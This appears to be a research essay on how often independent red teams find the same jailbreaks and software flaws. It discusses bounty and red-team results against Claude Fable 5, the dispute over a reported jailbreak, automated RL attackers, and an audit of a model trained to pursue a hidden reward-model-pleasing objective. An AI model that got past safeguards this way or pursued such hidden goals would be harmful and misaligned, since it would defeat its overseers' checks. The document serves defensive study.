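This suggests that skilled specialists and bounty participants have different discovery weights. If so, a bounty that turns up nothing is weak evidence that the specialists will also find nothing. The result doesn't prove that the institute would have beaten Anthropic's January classifiers, since GPT-5.5 has different safeguards. A fairer comparison would have both groups attack nearly the same safeguards, as they did before the release of Claude Fable 5.

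### Seven tests of nearly the same safeguards

In the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic reports what several groups found when they attacked the model's safeguards against misuse for hacking:

| Tester | Effort | Jailbreaks found by early June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public bounty | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two, each for a single task |
| Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | None |
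| UK AISI | A few hours, then about two more days | One for single questions, later extended to some steps of longer tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | At least ten days | One strategy that completed a difficult task, and several for simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours on one task | None |
| ALICE | Not given | None |
| Unnamed partner | 30 public jailbreaks, on single requests | None |

The seven tests did not all target the same model. The public bounty used an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with similar but not identical safeguards, and the three named companies mostly did the same. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5* quotes Anthropic's claim at launch that a bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours, but nearly all of those hours were spent on the older model. The private bounty on Fable 5 itself had received 2,000 submissions.

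The teams also worked under different conditions. Bounty participants could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after being blocked. Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind. It completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.

Luck is a possible but unlikely explanation for the UK AISI's early jailbreak. The public bounty produced about one jailbreak per 500 hours, and at that rate ten people working for five hours would have about a 10% chance of finding one. A better explanation is the difference in what counted as a success. The AISI's jailbreak got answers to single questions, whereas bounty participants had to complete a whole task. If the bounty had paid for single answers, it might have recorded many more finds.

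Trajectory Labs also got some answers to single questions, while spending about five days on the Boundary Point technique that the AISI had published. Because Trajectory Labs was using the AISI's method, the apparent agreement between the two teams is weak evidence of what it would have found alone.

Anthropic describes these jailbreaks mainly by what they unlocked. It reports that several teams got past the safeguards on simple requests and that none had a universal jailbreak. Readers would need a comparison of the techniques to tell whether any two teams exploited the same vulnerability.

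### The dispute over Fable 5

People made new claims of jailbreaks within days of Fable 5's release. They had not taken part in a shared test, and the parties disagreed about whether some of the claims described real jailbreaks.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and published screenshots of answers on topics including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also said that getting around the model's refusals leaves the separate classifiers intact, and that an attack is a true jailbreak only if it defeats those classifiers and gives meaningful help with something dangerous.

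That definition is narrower than the one used here, which also covers minor breaches. The choice of definition affects how often teams appear to agree. Most teams will have found nothing if the developer accepts only serious breaches, but they will have many more breaches to compare if it accepts every answer the model should have refused.

Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, writes that 11 jailbreaks already known to the bounty company 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on its first day. The corresponding numbers were 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. Hall calls 11 a minimum because Anthropic suspended access before 0DIN had finished testing. 0DIN makes money from jailbreak reports, so it has an interest in showing that jailbreaks are plentiful, although its figures also show a large improvement by Anthropic.

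Differences in testing may explain why these results differ from those of the unnamed partner, which tried 30 public jailbreaks without success. That partner tested only requests related to cyberattacks, and 0DIN may have used different jailbreaks, requests and standards of success.

0DIN's numbers also illustrate how better safeguards could make red teams agree more often. Suppose two teams each try the company's known jailbreaks in random order until one works. If every working jailbreak succeeds reliably, their first successes match once in 130 cases on Opus 4.7 and once in 11 on Fable 5. The teams match more often on Fable 5 because the developer has removed most of the alternatives, even though the teams themselves are no more alike. The antibiotic experiments suggested this pattern, but it depends on both teams starting from the same collection.

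The most consequential claim came from an Amazon report, which led the US government to restrict access to the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on 12 June, called the finding a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said that the government had so far given the company only verbal evidence. The demonstration Anthropic had reviewed identified a few minor software flaws that were already known. Anthropic added that outside and internal teams had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. It also said that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would halt almost all new releases if regulators applied that standard to every developer.

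The administration took the report more seriously. According to CNAS, the administration attributed the jailbreak to a "highly credible trusted partner", and the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access to the model. CNAS considered the jailbreak's severity unresolved in late June and criticised the lack of a standing government process to assess such reports.

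By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also said that the US testing centre, CAISI, had examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak is consistent with the Amazon find, which everyone involved seems to have treated as narrow. They disagreed about how much harm a narrow jailbreak could do. Anthropic's tests with weaker models are relevant evidence on that question, but they cover only what the Amazon researchers had demonstrated, and the researchers' technique may be able to unlock more.

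It is harder to judge whether the teams found the same jailbreaks. The AISI's jailbreak before release and Amazon's after it both got the model to help find software flaws, so they match in the behaviour they unlocked, but they may have used different techniques. Researchers at other companies also reportedly jailbroke Fable 5. If they had all independently arrived at Amazon's technique, this would be a striking case of convergence, but Anthropic understood on 12 June that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

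### Four teams and one planted flaw

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) came closer to controlled replication in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to pursue the hidden objective of getting high scores from the automated systems that rate a model's answers during training, even where those systems are known to be wrong. Four teams then examined the model for worrying behaviour without knowing the objective or how the model had been trained.

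Three of the four teams found the objective. They had access to the model's internal parameters and training data, and they used several methods, including analyzing the model's internal workings and searching the data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, as an ordinary user would, and did not find it.

The three successful teams agreed completely, but the experiment had only one planted flaw, so any two teams that succeeded had to match. In the formula, m is 1 and P₂ is 1. The experiment measures how likely a team is to find a particular flaw. The fourth team's failure suggests that access has a large effect on that likelihood, though one team is weak evidence.

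A planted flaw also differs from a natural one because the experimenters know it exists, can recognise it when a team reports it, and can choose how hard it is to find. In an ordinary model, nobody knows how many vulnerabilities there are, and people must decide afterwards whether two reports describe the same one. A hidden objective is also a different kind of problem from a jailbreak, because it is a goal the model has learned to pursue, while a jailbreak is a way for an attacker to get past the model's safeguards.

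An experiment with many planted flaws would be more informative about matching. If experimenters planted 20 flaws and recorded which one each team found first, they could calculate P₂ without arguing over categories. But the discovery weights would partly reflect which flaws they chose to plant. They would see many matches if they planted one obvious flaw among 19 obscure ones, but few if all 20 were equally obscure.

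### Counting first finds in contest records

Records of natural jailbreaks avoid that problem, and the later of the two contests could supply some of the missing counts. For each model and scenario, an analyst would take every participant's first success and categorize it without knowing who had submitted it. The share of participant pairs whose first successes fall in the same category would then estimate P₂ for that target. The analyst would have to keep identical submissions by different people, since they are the clearest matches.

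Comparing Opus 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro would be useful because participants broke Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the contest's two main rounds and Gemini in all of them. If stronger safeguards leave fewer jailbreaks that work, people who broke Opus in a given scenario should have found the same jailbreak more often than people who broke Gemini in that scenario. However, participants broke Opus only about 60 times in total, and if a few people had most of those successes, there would be too few pairs of participants to compare for a firm answer.

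Dziemian and colleagues have given the full data to the UK AISI and CAISI, and each developer has received the attacks on its own models. The researchers plan to hold new contests every quarter. Asking participants in those contests where they got each idea would help to separate independent discoveries from techniques that several people had read about.

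## How does choosing where to search change the chance of a match?

Participants in the Gray Swan contests chose which model and scenario to attack, and many reused an attack once it had worked. A red team reads each response, develops the ideas that partly worked and drops the rest, so its discovery weights depend on how it searches as well as on the model it attacks. The comparison with evolution first fails here, because bacterial mutations arise whether or not they are useful, and a mutation that helps a little does not make better ones of the same kind arise more often.

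### A model of directed search

A simple invented model illustrates how much the choice of where to search can matter, though nobody has fitted it to red-teaming data. Suppose vulnerability i has effect size sᵢ, measured here by success rate, and a team finds it first with probability proportional to sᵢ^β.

With β = 0, the team is equally likely to find each vulnerability first. With β = 1, the search is undirected, so the team tries everything equally often and finds each vulnerability in proportion to how often it works. With β above 1, the team also spends a larger share of its attempts on the vulnerabilities that work most often.

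A team can reach β = 2 without planning its search. If it follows up a lead only when the same attack works twice in a row, its chance of picking up vulnerability i on a given try is sᵢ². An automated attacker that learns from its own successes may reach a much higher β. Suppose it starts by trying every vulnerability equally often, and each round of training multiplies a vulnerability's share of the attempts by its success rate, then rescales the shares to add up to one. After t rounds, the shares are proportional to sᵢ^t. The chance that the next success comes from vulnerability i is then proportional to sᵢ^(t+1), so β rises by one each round.

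If the chance that an effect s exceeds x falls as 1/x^α, the weights s^β have tail exponent α/β. This is because s^β exceeds y exactly when s exceeds y^(1/β), and the chance of that falls as 1/y^(α/β). The table shows the result for Pareto-distributed effects with α = 3.

| β | Tail exponent of the weights | Mean P₂, 10,000 vulnerabilities | Mean P₂, 1,000,000 vulnerabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
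| 0 | None (all weights equal) | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.00013 | 0.0000013 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.0045 | 0.00045 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Undirected search gives a P₂ that falls as 1/n, as it would with a light tail. At β = 2, mean P₂ falls only as 1/√n. At β = 4, the exponent is 0.75. Das and Krug found that the mean stops falling when the exponent is below 1, so here it stays near 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 whatever n is. Directed search can therefore make discovery heavy-tailed even when the effects alone would make matches rare. It also makes P₂ hard to predict for any one model, since at an exponent of 0.75 the standard deviation is 0.25, as large as the mean.

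The 100% ceiling on success rates limits this. The largest of n effects is about n^(1/α) times the smallest, whatever the value of β. If success rates run from 1% to 100%, the ceiling begins to matter at about 100³, or a million, vulnerabilities. If they run from 10% to 100%, it begins to matter at about 1,000, and well above that number P₂ falls as 1/n even at β = 4.

The value of β for real teams is unclear, and a single value may not describe them. In the later Gray Swan contest, strategies varied 120-fold in popularity but less than threefold in success rate. If success alone had determined popularity, popularity would have had to rise with more than the fourth power of the success rate. Habit and prior knowledge probably explain much of the difference in popularity.

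People sometimes concentrate their attempts where success is unlikely. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges that involved getting past a language model's protections. About a quarter of all attempts were on the hardest challenge, where 0.03% succeeded. Presumably people move on from challenges they have solved and keep trying the ones they haven't.

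Only 1.97% of attempts succeeded, yet people eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they tried. They could have solved nearly as many by repetition without learning, because at a success rate of 1.97%, 32 attempts (the average per person and challenge) would include at least one success 47% of the time. That average overstates how many attempts most people made, since half of them made 18 or fewer in total. On the other hand, the hardest challenges lower the overall success rate. These totals therefore can't show how much people learned.

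### Keeping only the worst find

Teams' findings can also become more alike after the search, when they decide what to report. Suppose a team makes 50 independent finds, possibly with repeats, and reports only the most severe. If the worst vulnerability has a discovery weight of 0.05, the team misses it in all 50 finds with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08, and therefore reports it with probability 0.92. Two such teams both report it with probability 0.85. If each team reported only its first find, that probability would be 0.0025.

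Comparing the teams' worst finds instead of their first finds makes a match more likely even when every vulnerability is equally likely to be found. Suppose a model has 1,000 such vulnerabilities, and each team's 50 finds include any given one with probability c, about 0.049. The teams' worst finds match if both teams found the worst vulnerability that at least one of them found. The probability of this is c²/(2c − c²) = c/(2 − c), or about 2.5%, compared with 0.1% for first finds.

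Competition among mutations in large populations filters out those with small benefits in much the same way. *Genetic draft, selective interference, and population genetics of rapid adaptation* (2013) reports that when effects have a long tail, only the mutations with the largest effects have any chance of spreading to the whole population.

The two filters select for different things, though. Competition between mutations favours rapid growth, which already makes a mutation more likely to fix. A red team selects for severity, which may be unrelated to how easy a vulnerability is to find. A team can only report what it has found, so if the worst vulnerability has a weight of only 0.001, a team with 50 finds reports it about 5% of the time, and two such teams both report it about once in 400 cases.

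The 2013 review also notes that this simple account of competition leaves out cases where several mutations with moderate effects together outcompete a single mutation with a large effect. Red teams could similarly combine moderate vulnerabilities into an attack more serious than the worst single vulnerability they found. So two teams that found the same worst vulnerability might still submit different reports.

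The figure of 0.85 depends heavily on the 50 finds being independent. If they are really ten versions each of five ideas, a team has had only five chances to find the worst vulnerability. The probability that a given team reports it is then 0.23, and the probability that both do is 0.05. The number of successes a team lists is therefore a poor guide to how thoroughly it has searched.

### Attackers that learn only from success

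Automated attackers often produce lists of this kind. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained one language model to attack another by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The reward depended only on whether an attack succeeded. Tava ran the training three times and measured how much attacks on the same request differed in meaning, using the same kind of numerical comparison used for the Gray Swan clusters.

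After 24 updates, the attacks were 61% to 63% as spread out as the untrained attacker's, and near-duplicates had risen from at most 4.5% of attacks to between 13% and 21%. In two of the runs, the spread first grew to 1.4 and 1.7 times its starting value. Part of the decline comes from the attacks getting longer, since longer texts tend to score as more alike. After a rough correction for length, 68% to 72% of the original spread remains. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing interim results, which could make the narrowing look somewhat more certain than it is.

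In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava investigated why attacks become less diverse. Attacks that most resembled an earlier success succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than other attacks. An attacker that imitates its successes is therefore following a real signal, though that signal could come from the automated judge's preferences rather than from a weakness in the target. Diversity also fell when the target model never changed, and it fell sooner. By the end of two of the experiment's three versions, at least 80% of the attacks in each round began with the same four words.

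Tava also calculated the sum of the squared shares of seven broad attack families, which is P₂ computed from an attacker's own output. In one of the original runs, this sum fell from 0.400 to 0.277, so the effective number of families rose from 2.5 to 3.6. Over the same period, the distance between attacks within a family fell by more than a third. Comparing this attacker's finds by family would therefore suggest that it was diversifying, while comparing individual attacks would show the opposite.

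### Rewards for novelty

Organisers can instead lower the chance that first finds match by getting teams to spread their effort more evenly. For the five vulnerabilities with weights from 0.6 to 0.05, P₂ drops from 0.415 to 0.254 if half of each team's first finds come from its usual search and half from an even search of all five. This mix halves each weight's distance from equality. P₂'s excess over its floor of 0.2 depends on the squares of those distances, so it falls by three-quarters.

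A bounty that pays only the first person to report a flaw should work similarly. Somebody else has probably already reported the obvious flaws, so participants have a reason to look elsewhere.

Another approach is to require the search to cover every category of failure. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an automated search that had to cover six categories and keep its prompts varied. It found 47 vulnerabilities in one model, across all six categories. When they removed the coverage requirement, it found 44, but in only two categories. When they removed only the variety requirement, it found 39 in four categories.

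If two teams each spread their finds across categories as the full search did, a random find from each would fall in the same category 18% of the time, close to the minimum of one in six. Without the coverage requirement, that chance would be at least 50% if both teams searched only the same two categories, and zero if they searched entirely different ones. But coverage requirements make whole reports look more alike, because two teams that cover all six categories agree completely on a checklist of categories even if they have no vulnerability in common.

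Coverage is also weak evidence about the weights. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) describes an automated pipeline whose first 500 successes covered all nine of its risk categories and all 12 of its attack strategies. If the successes were spread evenly over the strategies, P₂ by strategy would be 0.08. If 489 used one strategy and the other 11 strategies appeared once each, coverage would still be complete, but P₂ would be 0.96.

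Developers can also reward an automated attacker for novelty during training, but the attacker may then earn that reward with superficial changes. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) multiplied a score for success by a score for diversity. They found that an attacker could easily raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text, so they added a penalty for length.

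*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in two later attackers, which mostly reworded a few strategies despite measures to keep them varied. The researchers listed the strategies each attacker had discovered so far and scored, from 0 to 1, how well the list accounted for attacks from a separate collection. Against one target model, the first attacker's score levelled off at about 0.20. The second attacker recorded more successes (7,132 compared with 4,282), but its score also levelled off.

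He and colleagues then rewarded an attacker for successes that its list of strategies explained poorly. They rebuilt the list regularly and kept the old entries, so the attacker could not earn the reward again by returning to an earlier strategy. The attacker's coverage kept rising and reached about 0.60. Against a second target it reached 0.77, compared with about 0.35 for the first of the older attackers. All of these scores come from a single collection of unseen attacks and were graded by a language model, so the size of the improvement is less certain than its direction.

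In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a diversity reward made successful attacks less alike but slightly lowered success on familiar tasks. With some settings, the same reward made training collapse, and the researchers could not explain why.

### Early luck

A team that keeps finding similar jailbreaks will not necessarily find the same ones as another team. Tava's three original runs began from the same models and ended about equally narrow, but with different mixes of attacks. The same attack family led in all three by the end, with 79% of successes in the first run, 63% in the second and 32% in the third.

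Those shares give a rough estimate of how often a success from one run would belong to the same family as a success from another. At the first update, this was around 40% of the time. By the last update, it was just over half for the first two runs, but less than a third when either was paired with the third. Every run had become more repetitive, but the runs did not agree more on average. There were only three runs, and each attacker trained against its own changing target, which may account for some of the difference.

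Runs with identical settings can differ very early. Two versions of Tava's second experiment had the same settings for the first two rounds, but by the end of the second round one attacker's spread had shrunk to 0.92 of its starting value and the other's had grown to 1.07. In the original runs, this measure varied about ten times as much from run to run over the first two updates as over the last four, so the final amount of narrowing was much more repeatable than the early changes.

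This is path dependence, in which early chance events shape later ones. In the extreme case, a team never leaves the region where it first succeeds. If there are ten equally promising regions, two such teams have a 10% chance of making their first finds in the same one. If they do, all their later finds come from that region too; otherwise, their reports have no region in common. If both teams had kept searching all ten regions evenly, ten finds each would almost certainly have given them at least one region in common.

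Teams that learn from their results are more likely to choose the same region when one region is better and they gather enough evidence before committing. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time in one region and 1% in another. Teams that try both equally and commit after their first success choose the better region two-thirds of the time, so two teams choose the same region 56% of the time. If they make 1,000 attempts in each region before committing, each team chooses the better one about 97% of the time, and both choose the same region in more than 90% of cases.

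However, learning makes teams' first finds match less often if the teams are good at exploiting different vulnerabilities. For example, two equally skilled teams might each specialise in a different one of two vulnerabilities, succeeding twice as often with it as with the other. With undirected search, their first finds would match 44% of the time. At β = 4, each team would nearly always find its own speciality first, and the match rate would fall to 11%. If both teams had the same speciality, the same change in β would raise the match rate from 56% to 89%.

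If two teams recorded the order of their finds, a developer could tell whether they were converging or settling in different areas. Higher agreement among the fiftieth finds than among the first would suggest that feedback is drawing the teams to the same weaknesses. If agreement falls while each team's own finds become more alike, the teams have probably settled in different areas, and extending either team's contract may add less than hiring a third team to start afresh.

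## What do shared knowledge, shared tools and patching do to independence?

Two teams may find the same weakness because feedback from the model leads them both to it, or because they started with the same ideas. If the teams had nothing in common, they would hardly ever find the same weaknesses, even if a few vulnerabilities dominated each team's findings.

### Two teams with unrelated weights

As before, two teams with different discovery weights u and v for the same n vulnerabilities match with probability u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ. Suppose that the two lists come from independent draws, and that the second team is no more likely to favour one vulnerability than another. The v's then all have the same expected value, which must be 1/n because they add up to one. The first team's weights also add up to one, so the average match probability is

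(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) × 1/n = 1/n

When two teams' weights are unrelated, their chance of a match doesn't depend on the tail exponent α. With α = 0.5 and 10,000 vulnerabilities, such teams match once in 10,000 cases, while teams with the same weights match half the time on average. Each team would still be predictable by itself, since it would repeat its first find half the time if it could forget its work and start again.

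Heavy tails therefore produce convergence only when teams rank the vulnerabilities alike. Replicate populations of bacteria meet this condition because they start out identical. For red teams, the shared ranking could come from the model itself, if some of its vulnerabilities are easy for everyone to exploit, or from common training, published attacks and shared tools. A developer trying to anticipate attackers needs to know which, because an attacker will probably also succeed with a vulnerability that is easy for everyone to exploit, but may never think of one that two teams found because their staff took a course the attacker didn't take.

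Most pairs of teams will have partly similar rankings. For the log-normal rates described earlier, let ρ be the correlation between the two teams' log rates. With enough vulnerabilities, the match probability approaches e^(ρσ²)/n. At σ = 2, that is 55/n when ρ is 1, 7.4/n when ρ is 0.5, and 1/n when ρ is 0. Teams with a correlation of 0.5 therefore match less than one-seventh as often as teams with identical rates.

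### A shared library

Suppose that each team has a 70% chance of making its first find with an attack from a shared library, and that two teams that both do so match half the time. Both first finds come from the library with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the library alone produces a match probability of 0.49 × 0.5, or about 0.25. The effective number is therefore about four, even if the teams' own searches cover thousands of vulnerabilities and never match. An attacker who had never seen the library would rarely make the same first find as either team.

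The library's effect grows with the square of its share, because it produces a match only when both teams use it. The resulting match probability is 0.06 at a share of 35% and 0.405 at 90%.

Teams share such material. Trajectory Labs, for example, used a technique that the UK AISI had published. A developer could remove much of the effect by trying the known attacks itself and asking outside teams to report only what those attacks missed.

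### Rediscovery in ordinary software

The best measurements of how often people find the same flaw come from ordinary software. A software flaw has a specific location in the code, and many projects record who reported it and whether someone else already had.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND Corporation report by Ablon and Bogart, studied a private collection of zero-day flaws, which are unknown to the software's maker. CyberScoop quotes their estimate that others discover about 5.7% of such a collection within a year, and adds that the share was only 40% after 14 years. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* puts the risk that others discover a flaw in the first 90 days below 1%, and describes the data as small and potentially idiosyncratic.

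If others had the same 5.7% chance of finding each flaw every year, they would have found 56% of the flaws after 14 years. We would expect a lower figure if some flaws were much easier to find than others, because the easy ones would be found early and the hard ones would remain. But in that case, others should have found more than about 1.4% in the first 90 days, so the evidence that some flaws are much easier to find is mixed.

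*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found higher rates in public records. Of more than 2,600 mostly serious flaws, 12.7% had been reported by at least two parties. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android.

These are corrected figures. In *What You See Is What You Get* (2017), Herr and Schneier acknowledged that many duplicates in their original Chrome data came from Google's automated testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw several times. Their first correction put the Chrome rate between 6% and 9%, and a fuller check a few months later produced the 10.8%, so the rate evidently depends a good deal on how one counts duplicates.

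Herr and Schneier's team also counted a flaw as rediscovered when two parties found it with the same tool. This makes sense if the concern is attackers, who can use the tool too. It is a drawback for studying independence, because the rate combines flaws that are easy for everyone to find with flaws that one popular tool happens to catch.

Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) provided cleaner data in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*. They examined more than 31,000 reports on the browsers Firefox and Chromium (the open-source basis of Chrome) and removed repeat reports by the same person. In the versions that ordinary users run, more than one person had found 8.63% of Chromium's flaws and 9.27% of Firefox's.

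They also found that internal staff, outside bug hunters and real attackers discovered significantly different kinds of flaws. The difference between staff and bug hunters is good news for a developer who hires outsiders to look where its own staff don't. But bug hunters also differed from attackers, which means some of their effort went into flaws that attackers weren't using.

A rediscovery rate, the share of flaws reported more than once, can be much higher than the probability that two finders report the same flaw. The Chrome data contain 1,798 flaws, of which 195 had a duplicate report. If each of those had exactly one duplicate, there were 1,993 reports, which form nearly two million pairs. Both reports described the same flaw in only 195 of those pairs, or about one in 10,000. The chance would be higher for two people searching the same version, because the reports span eight years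 and many flaws existed for only part of that time. A tenth of Chrome's serious flaws can have two finders, even though any two finders rarely report the same flaw, because so many people search Chrome.

### Many people with similar AI models

Duplicate reports became a common complaint in 2026. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, said the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week two years earlier (quoted in Willison, 2026). By April 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, most of them correct. Every day, two people reported the same bug, found with the same or slightly different tools, which Tarreau said had never happened before.

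Linux Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List* reports that Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, complained of "different people finding the same things with the same tools". Many of the bugs had been fixed weeks earlier. According to Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow*, under the kernel's documentation, people should now treat most bugs they find with AI as public, on the grounds that others can find them with the same tools.

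This matters for embargoes, the periods when finders and maintainers keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix. Lang (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that Red Hat was seeing independent groups that use AI language models report the same flaw before its embargo ended. In October, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended, according to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026).

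Duplicates can become more common simply because more reports arrive, even if people's searches are no more alike. Suppose that any two reports to the kernel list within the same four weeks have a one-in-1,000 chance of describing the same bug. At the old rate, about ten reports would arrive in that time and form 45 pairs, so a duplicate would appear in roughly one four-week period in 22. At the new rate, about 200 reports would form 19,900 pairs and produce about 20 duplicates, or nearly one a day. The change Tarreau described could therefore have happened with no change in the match probability.

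The number of people searching for software flaws has grown. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 credited finders of publicly catalogued flaws from January to October 2026, compared with 3,987 in the same months of 2025. They could not tell how much of the growth was due to AI. Records that name an AI system as the finder make up less than 3% of the total, but most records name no tool.

The most useful estimate comes from the file-sharing software Samba. Bagnall (2026), replying in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, guessed that people report "maybe a third of valid security bugs" more than once. That is more than three times the browser rates from 2023, but it is one developer's impression of one project. We also can't convert it into a match probability without knowing how many people now search Samba for bugs.

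Bagnall also observed that the invalid reports were all invalid in different ways. If this held generally, agreement between two AI-assisted reports would be good evidence that the flaw was real. But an experiment with repeated scans found that AI models can make the same mistake.

### Scanning the same code five times

Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, tested how often one AI model finds the same flaws when it scans the same code repeatedly. They work for Snyk, which sells a conventional code scanner. Claude models in five configurations scanned each of ten small JavaScript projects five times per configuration, with the same instructions. The reference list was 44 flaws that Snyk's own scanner had found.

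When a model found a flaw on the reference list, it usually found it in all five runs (134 of 158 findings). The models also reported 161 findings that weren't on the list, and 80 of these appeared in only one run. These counts are totals across the five configurations, so a flaw that several configurations found is counted once for each.

The contrast is partly due to the scoring. A finding matched the reference list if it had the right type of flaw, anywhere in the project. Findings outside the list matched between two runs only if they had the same type, file and line. As with jailbreaks, looser categories produce more matches.

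The figure of 80 out of 161 also understates how repeatable the extra findings were, because a finding that appears in all five runs produces five reports and a one-off finding produces only one. Tal and colleagues' counts imply that an extra finding picked at random from one run has about a 54% chance of appearing in another run of the same configuration. For findings on the reference list, the chance is at least about 95%.

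The repeated findings were also sometimes wrong. In one project, all 25 runs reported a database vulnerability in code that only looked as if it queried a database. In another, all 25 reported one that was probably real but that Snyk's scanner had missed. Five reports from runs of the same model are therefore much weaker evidence than five from people who work differently.

The configurations also varied widely. One produced only five extra findings, all of which appeared more than once, while another produced 60, of which 37 appeared only once. Two red teams using the same configuration, if it were the second, could still submit quite different lists.

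### Ten models and the same 95 flaws

Changing the tool while keeping the target fixed would help show whether a shared ranking comes from the tool or the target. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) did roughly this in *HoF-Bench*, testing ten small or inexpensive AI models from several developers on 95 known flaws. Each model scanned the relevant files four times, both with and without a short security briefing that a model had written beforehand. The researchers work for or with AISLE, which sells AI-based flaw detection.

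With the briefing, all ten models found 21 of the flaws, and no model found 11 of them. If each model had found the same number of flaws but at random, we would expect all ten to find about 0.2 flaws in common and about 0.03 flaws to be missed by every model. The models therefore agreed strongly on which flaws were easy to find and which were hard.

Some of this agreement seems to come from the code. Eighteen of the 21 easiest flaws were in web applications written in JavaScript or PHP, while nine of the 11 that every model missed were in large programs written in C. Flaws in longer source files were also harder to find. Human searchers might well have the same difficulties.

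However, all ten models used the same instructions and procedure, and they had probably learned from overlapping training data. The flaws were already public, so some models may have read about them. AISLE's own AI system originally found all 95, so the set could favour flaws that suit this way of searching. Comparing the models with human teams on the same files would help separate these explanations.

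Repeated scans by the same model still found different flaws. When a model found a flaw in any of four identical scans, it missed that flaw in at least one of the others 62% of the time. One scan by each of the four best models found 68 flaws on average, compared with 65 for four scans by the best model. The gain is small, but it came despite the other three models being weaker, so differences in which flaws the models missed more than made up for the lower skill of those three.

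Other results suggest that AI-assisted searchers don't always find the same flaws. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested whether three other models could find six flaws publicly linked to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected partners. Each model received the files containing the flaws and had three attempts per flaw. Only six of the 54 attempts found the intended flaw, five by GPT-5.5 and one by a Claude Opus model.

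Four of the six successes were on the same flaw, a missing length check that was visible in one place in the code. The more capable model had presumably found many flaws that the others could not, but the others' successes mostly overlapped. Treating every AI-found bug as already public is therefore a cautious rule for maintainers, but it probably exaggerates how easily people with weaker models can find the harder bugs.

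In all these experiments, models searched code. Models that attack another model's safeguards may find the same flaws more often or less often, especially since they can learn from its replies.

### Patching the first finds

Developers usually fix reported jailbreaks. A fix changes how likely later teams are to find each vulnerability, which can undo some of the convergence that occurs when a few vulnerabilities dominate.

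Suppose that α is below 1, that the model has very many vulnerabilities, and that teams with the same weights attack it one after another. After each team's first find, the developer patches that vulnerability. Once the developer has patched j of them, the expected match probability among the rest is

⟨P₂⟩ = (1 − α)/(1 + jα)

This follows from the two-parameter law that Pitman and Yor described. Its second parameter, θ, is zero before any patch. If a team finds a vulnerability with probability proportional to its weight, then removing that vulnerability and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one gives a list that follows the same law, with θ raised by α. Each further removal of this kind raises θ by another α, so after j patches θ is jα and the mean of P₂ is (1 − α)/(1 + jα).

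| α | No patches | 1 patch | 2 patches | 5 patches | 10 patches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

P₂ falls because teams tend to find the dominant vulnerabilities first. If the developer patched vulnerabilities at random instead, the remaining rates would still be independent draws from the same distribution, and the mean of P₂ would stay at 1 − α. The decline is gradual even when the developer patches the vulnerabilities found first. At α = 0.5, 18 such patches bring the mean down to 0.05.

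With only a few vulnerabilities, patching may not reduce agreement. In the earlier example with weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, patching A lowers P₂ from 0.415 to 0.344. But if the first team finds B, patching it raises P₂ to 0.586, because A then has a larger share of what is left. Averaged over everything the first team might find, P₂ after one patch is 0.419, almost the same as before, because the patch often removes the dominant vulnerability but also leaves fewer alternatives.

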